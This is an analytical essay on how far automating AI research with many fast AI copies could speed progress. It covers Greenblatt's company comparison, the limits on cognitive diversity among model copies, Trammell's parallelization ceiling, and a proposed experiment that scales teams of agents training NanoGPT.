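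AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire progress in at most a tenth of its own time. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should speed up progress by a factor of at least about ten, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20. Anyone who expects a much smaller speed-up from automation has to explain why losing staff and time would slow research so much more than gaining them would speed it up.

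Greenblatt names low cognitive diversity as a possible weakness. AIs doing research could each match any individual human and still do worse as a group, because they fail to find the best ideas. Greenblatt then assumes that developers have reduced this problem enough that it makes little difference.

The comparison of SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp allows for losses that grow with team size. The workforce grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. With an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger, the two increases have about the same effect, since $5^{0.7}$ is 3.1 and $50^{0.3}$ is 3.2. These exponents are assumptions chosen to make the comparison cautious, not measurements of AI teams.

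One commenter worried that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's workers are also 50 times as fast and more capable. Even with a pessimistic exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed, so the number of workers was not the main advantage.

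That reply works well against simple duplication. If overlap lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.1, the extra workers would multiply the research input by 1.5 instead of 3.2, but the gain from faster thinking would stay the same. The reply works less well against shared blind spots, because a copy that thinks 50 times as fast reaches its usual ideas sooner but still misses what the other copies miss. Experiments could correct these blind spots, but AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for experiments than NormalCorp.

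Another commenter asked how such a system would discover what it was not thinking of. The response was to ask why this would be a bigger problem for AI researchers than for human ones, who also have blind spots, and to suggest that AI researchers might be more willing to experiment on their own methods. One reason it might be a bigger problem is that copies of a model have identical weights. Anthropic's nine Claude copies soon concentrated on a few kinds of method when they had no assigned directions.

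### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell calls the low diversity of today's AI teams "a severe limitation", because copies of one model have highly correlated biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have, so making every copy of Claude Fable 5 as smart as Einstein would not solve the problem.

He expects the limitation to be temporary. Neural networks are far easier to change than brains, so fine-tuning and continual learning should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. This is plausible but untested. Developers would have to make copies differ in ways that lead to good ideas, and the overlap between models from different companies suggests that separate training alone does not guarantee such differences. Copies that had learned different things might also be harder to coordinate.

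Trammell's main argument would apply even to a perfectly diverse team. With a fixed λ above zero, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

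He therefore adds a ceiling. If *R* is the raw amount of research labor and equipment, and *P* is the amount that current tools and organization can put to use at once, the simplest version of his idea is

$$\text{effective input} = \min(R, P)$$

He uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that raises *P*. Examples would include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of agents. In AI research, some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and agents have to make plans that do not repeat each other. Better ways of keeping copies from duplicating each other's work would therefore also raise the ceiling.

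Suppose a company has 10,000 AI researchers and could use up to 100,000. If the number it has grows tenfold each year and the number it can use only doubles, after two years it will have a million researchers but useful work for just 400,000.

Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI does all the research. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research inputs, the standard forecast of explosive growth holds. If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, explosive growth still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

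He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this ceiling has. If so, historical data are little help in estimating where the ceiling is. The change from people to AI could also raise the ceiling sharply, since new copies can start with the same weights and background information, which makes them easy to coordinate. These shared features are also partly why the copies overlap.

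### An experiment with growing teams

Trammell proposes measuring the limits of parallel work by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers would record how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The results could show the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better scaffolds and coordination tools change that size.

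Progress slows both because agents' ideas overlap and because the easy improvements go first. One could separate the two effects by letting a single agent work for much longer and comparing the team's progress with its record. If ten agents achieve in one day what the single agent achieves in four, their effective input is 4, which implies a λ of 0.6. If 100 agents match 16 days of the single agent's work, λ is still 0.6. If they match only five days, λ has dropped to 0.1 for the increase from 10 to 100 agents, and the team is close to a ceiling.

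A steady exponent up to thousands of agents would support the standard growth models over that range. Early flattening would support Trammell, and researchers could look for the cause by repeating the largest runs with assigned directions or a mixture of models. If those changes easily restored the gains, Greenblatt's assumption that developers can overcome low diversity would look reasonable. If the curve stayed flat even as the agents' ideas became more varied, the limit would more likely come from coordination or from experiments that must run one after another.

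*AgentRxiv* (2025), which predates the proposal, describes a small experiment of this kind. Three laboratories of AI agents worked in parallel and wrote 40 papers each for $280 in total, while a single laboratory had written 40 papers for $92. The three reached given levels of accuracy sooner but used computing power less efficiently, because some of their work was redundant. Comparing one laboratory with three cannot show where the gains level off. Tan and colleagues compared one agent with four on a training problem much like NanoGPT, but they divided a fixed budget among the four, whereas Trammell asks what happens as the total effort grows.

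NanoGPT would also be a favorable case for copies. Every experiment produces a score within minutes or hours, so a copy soon finds out when an idea fails. On problems without a quick score, a team could grow for a long time before anyone noticed that the newest copies were adding nothing.
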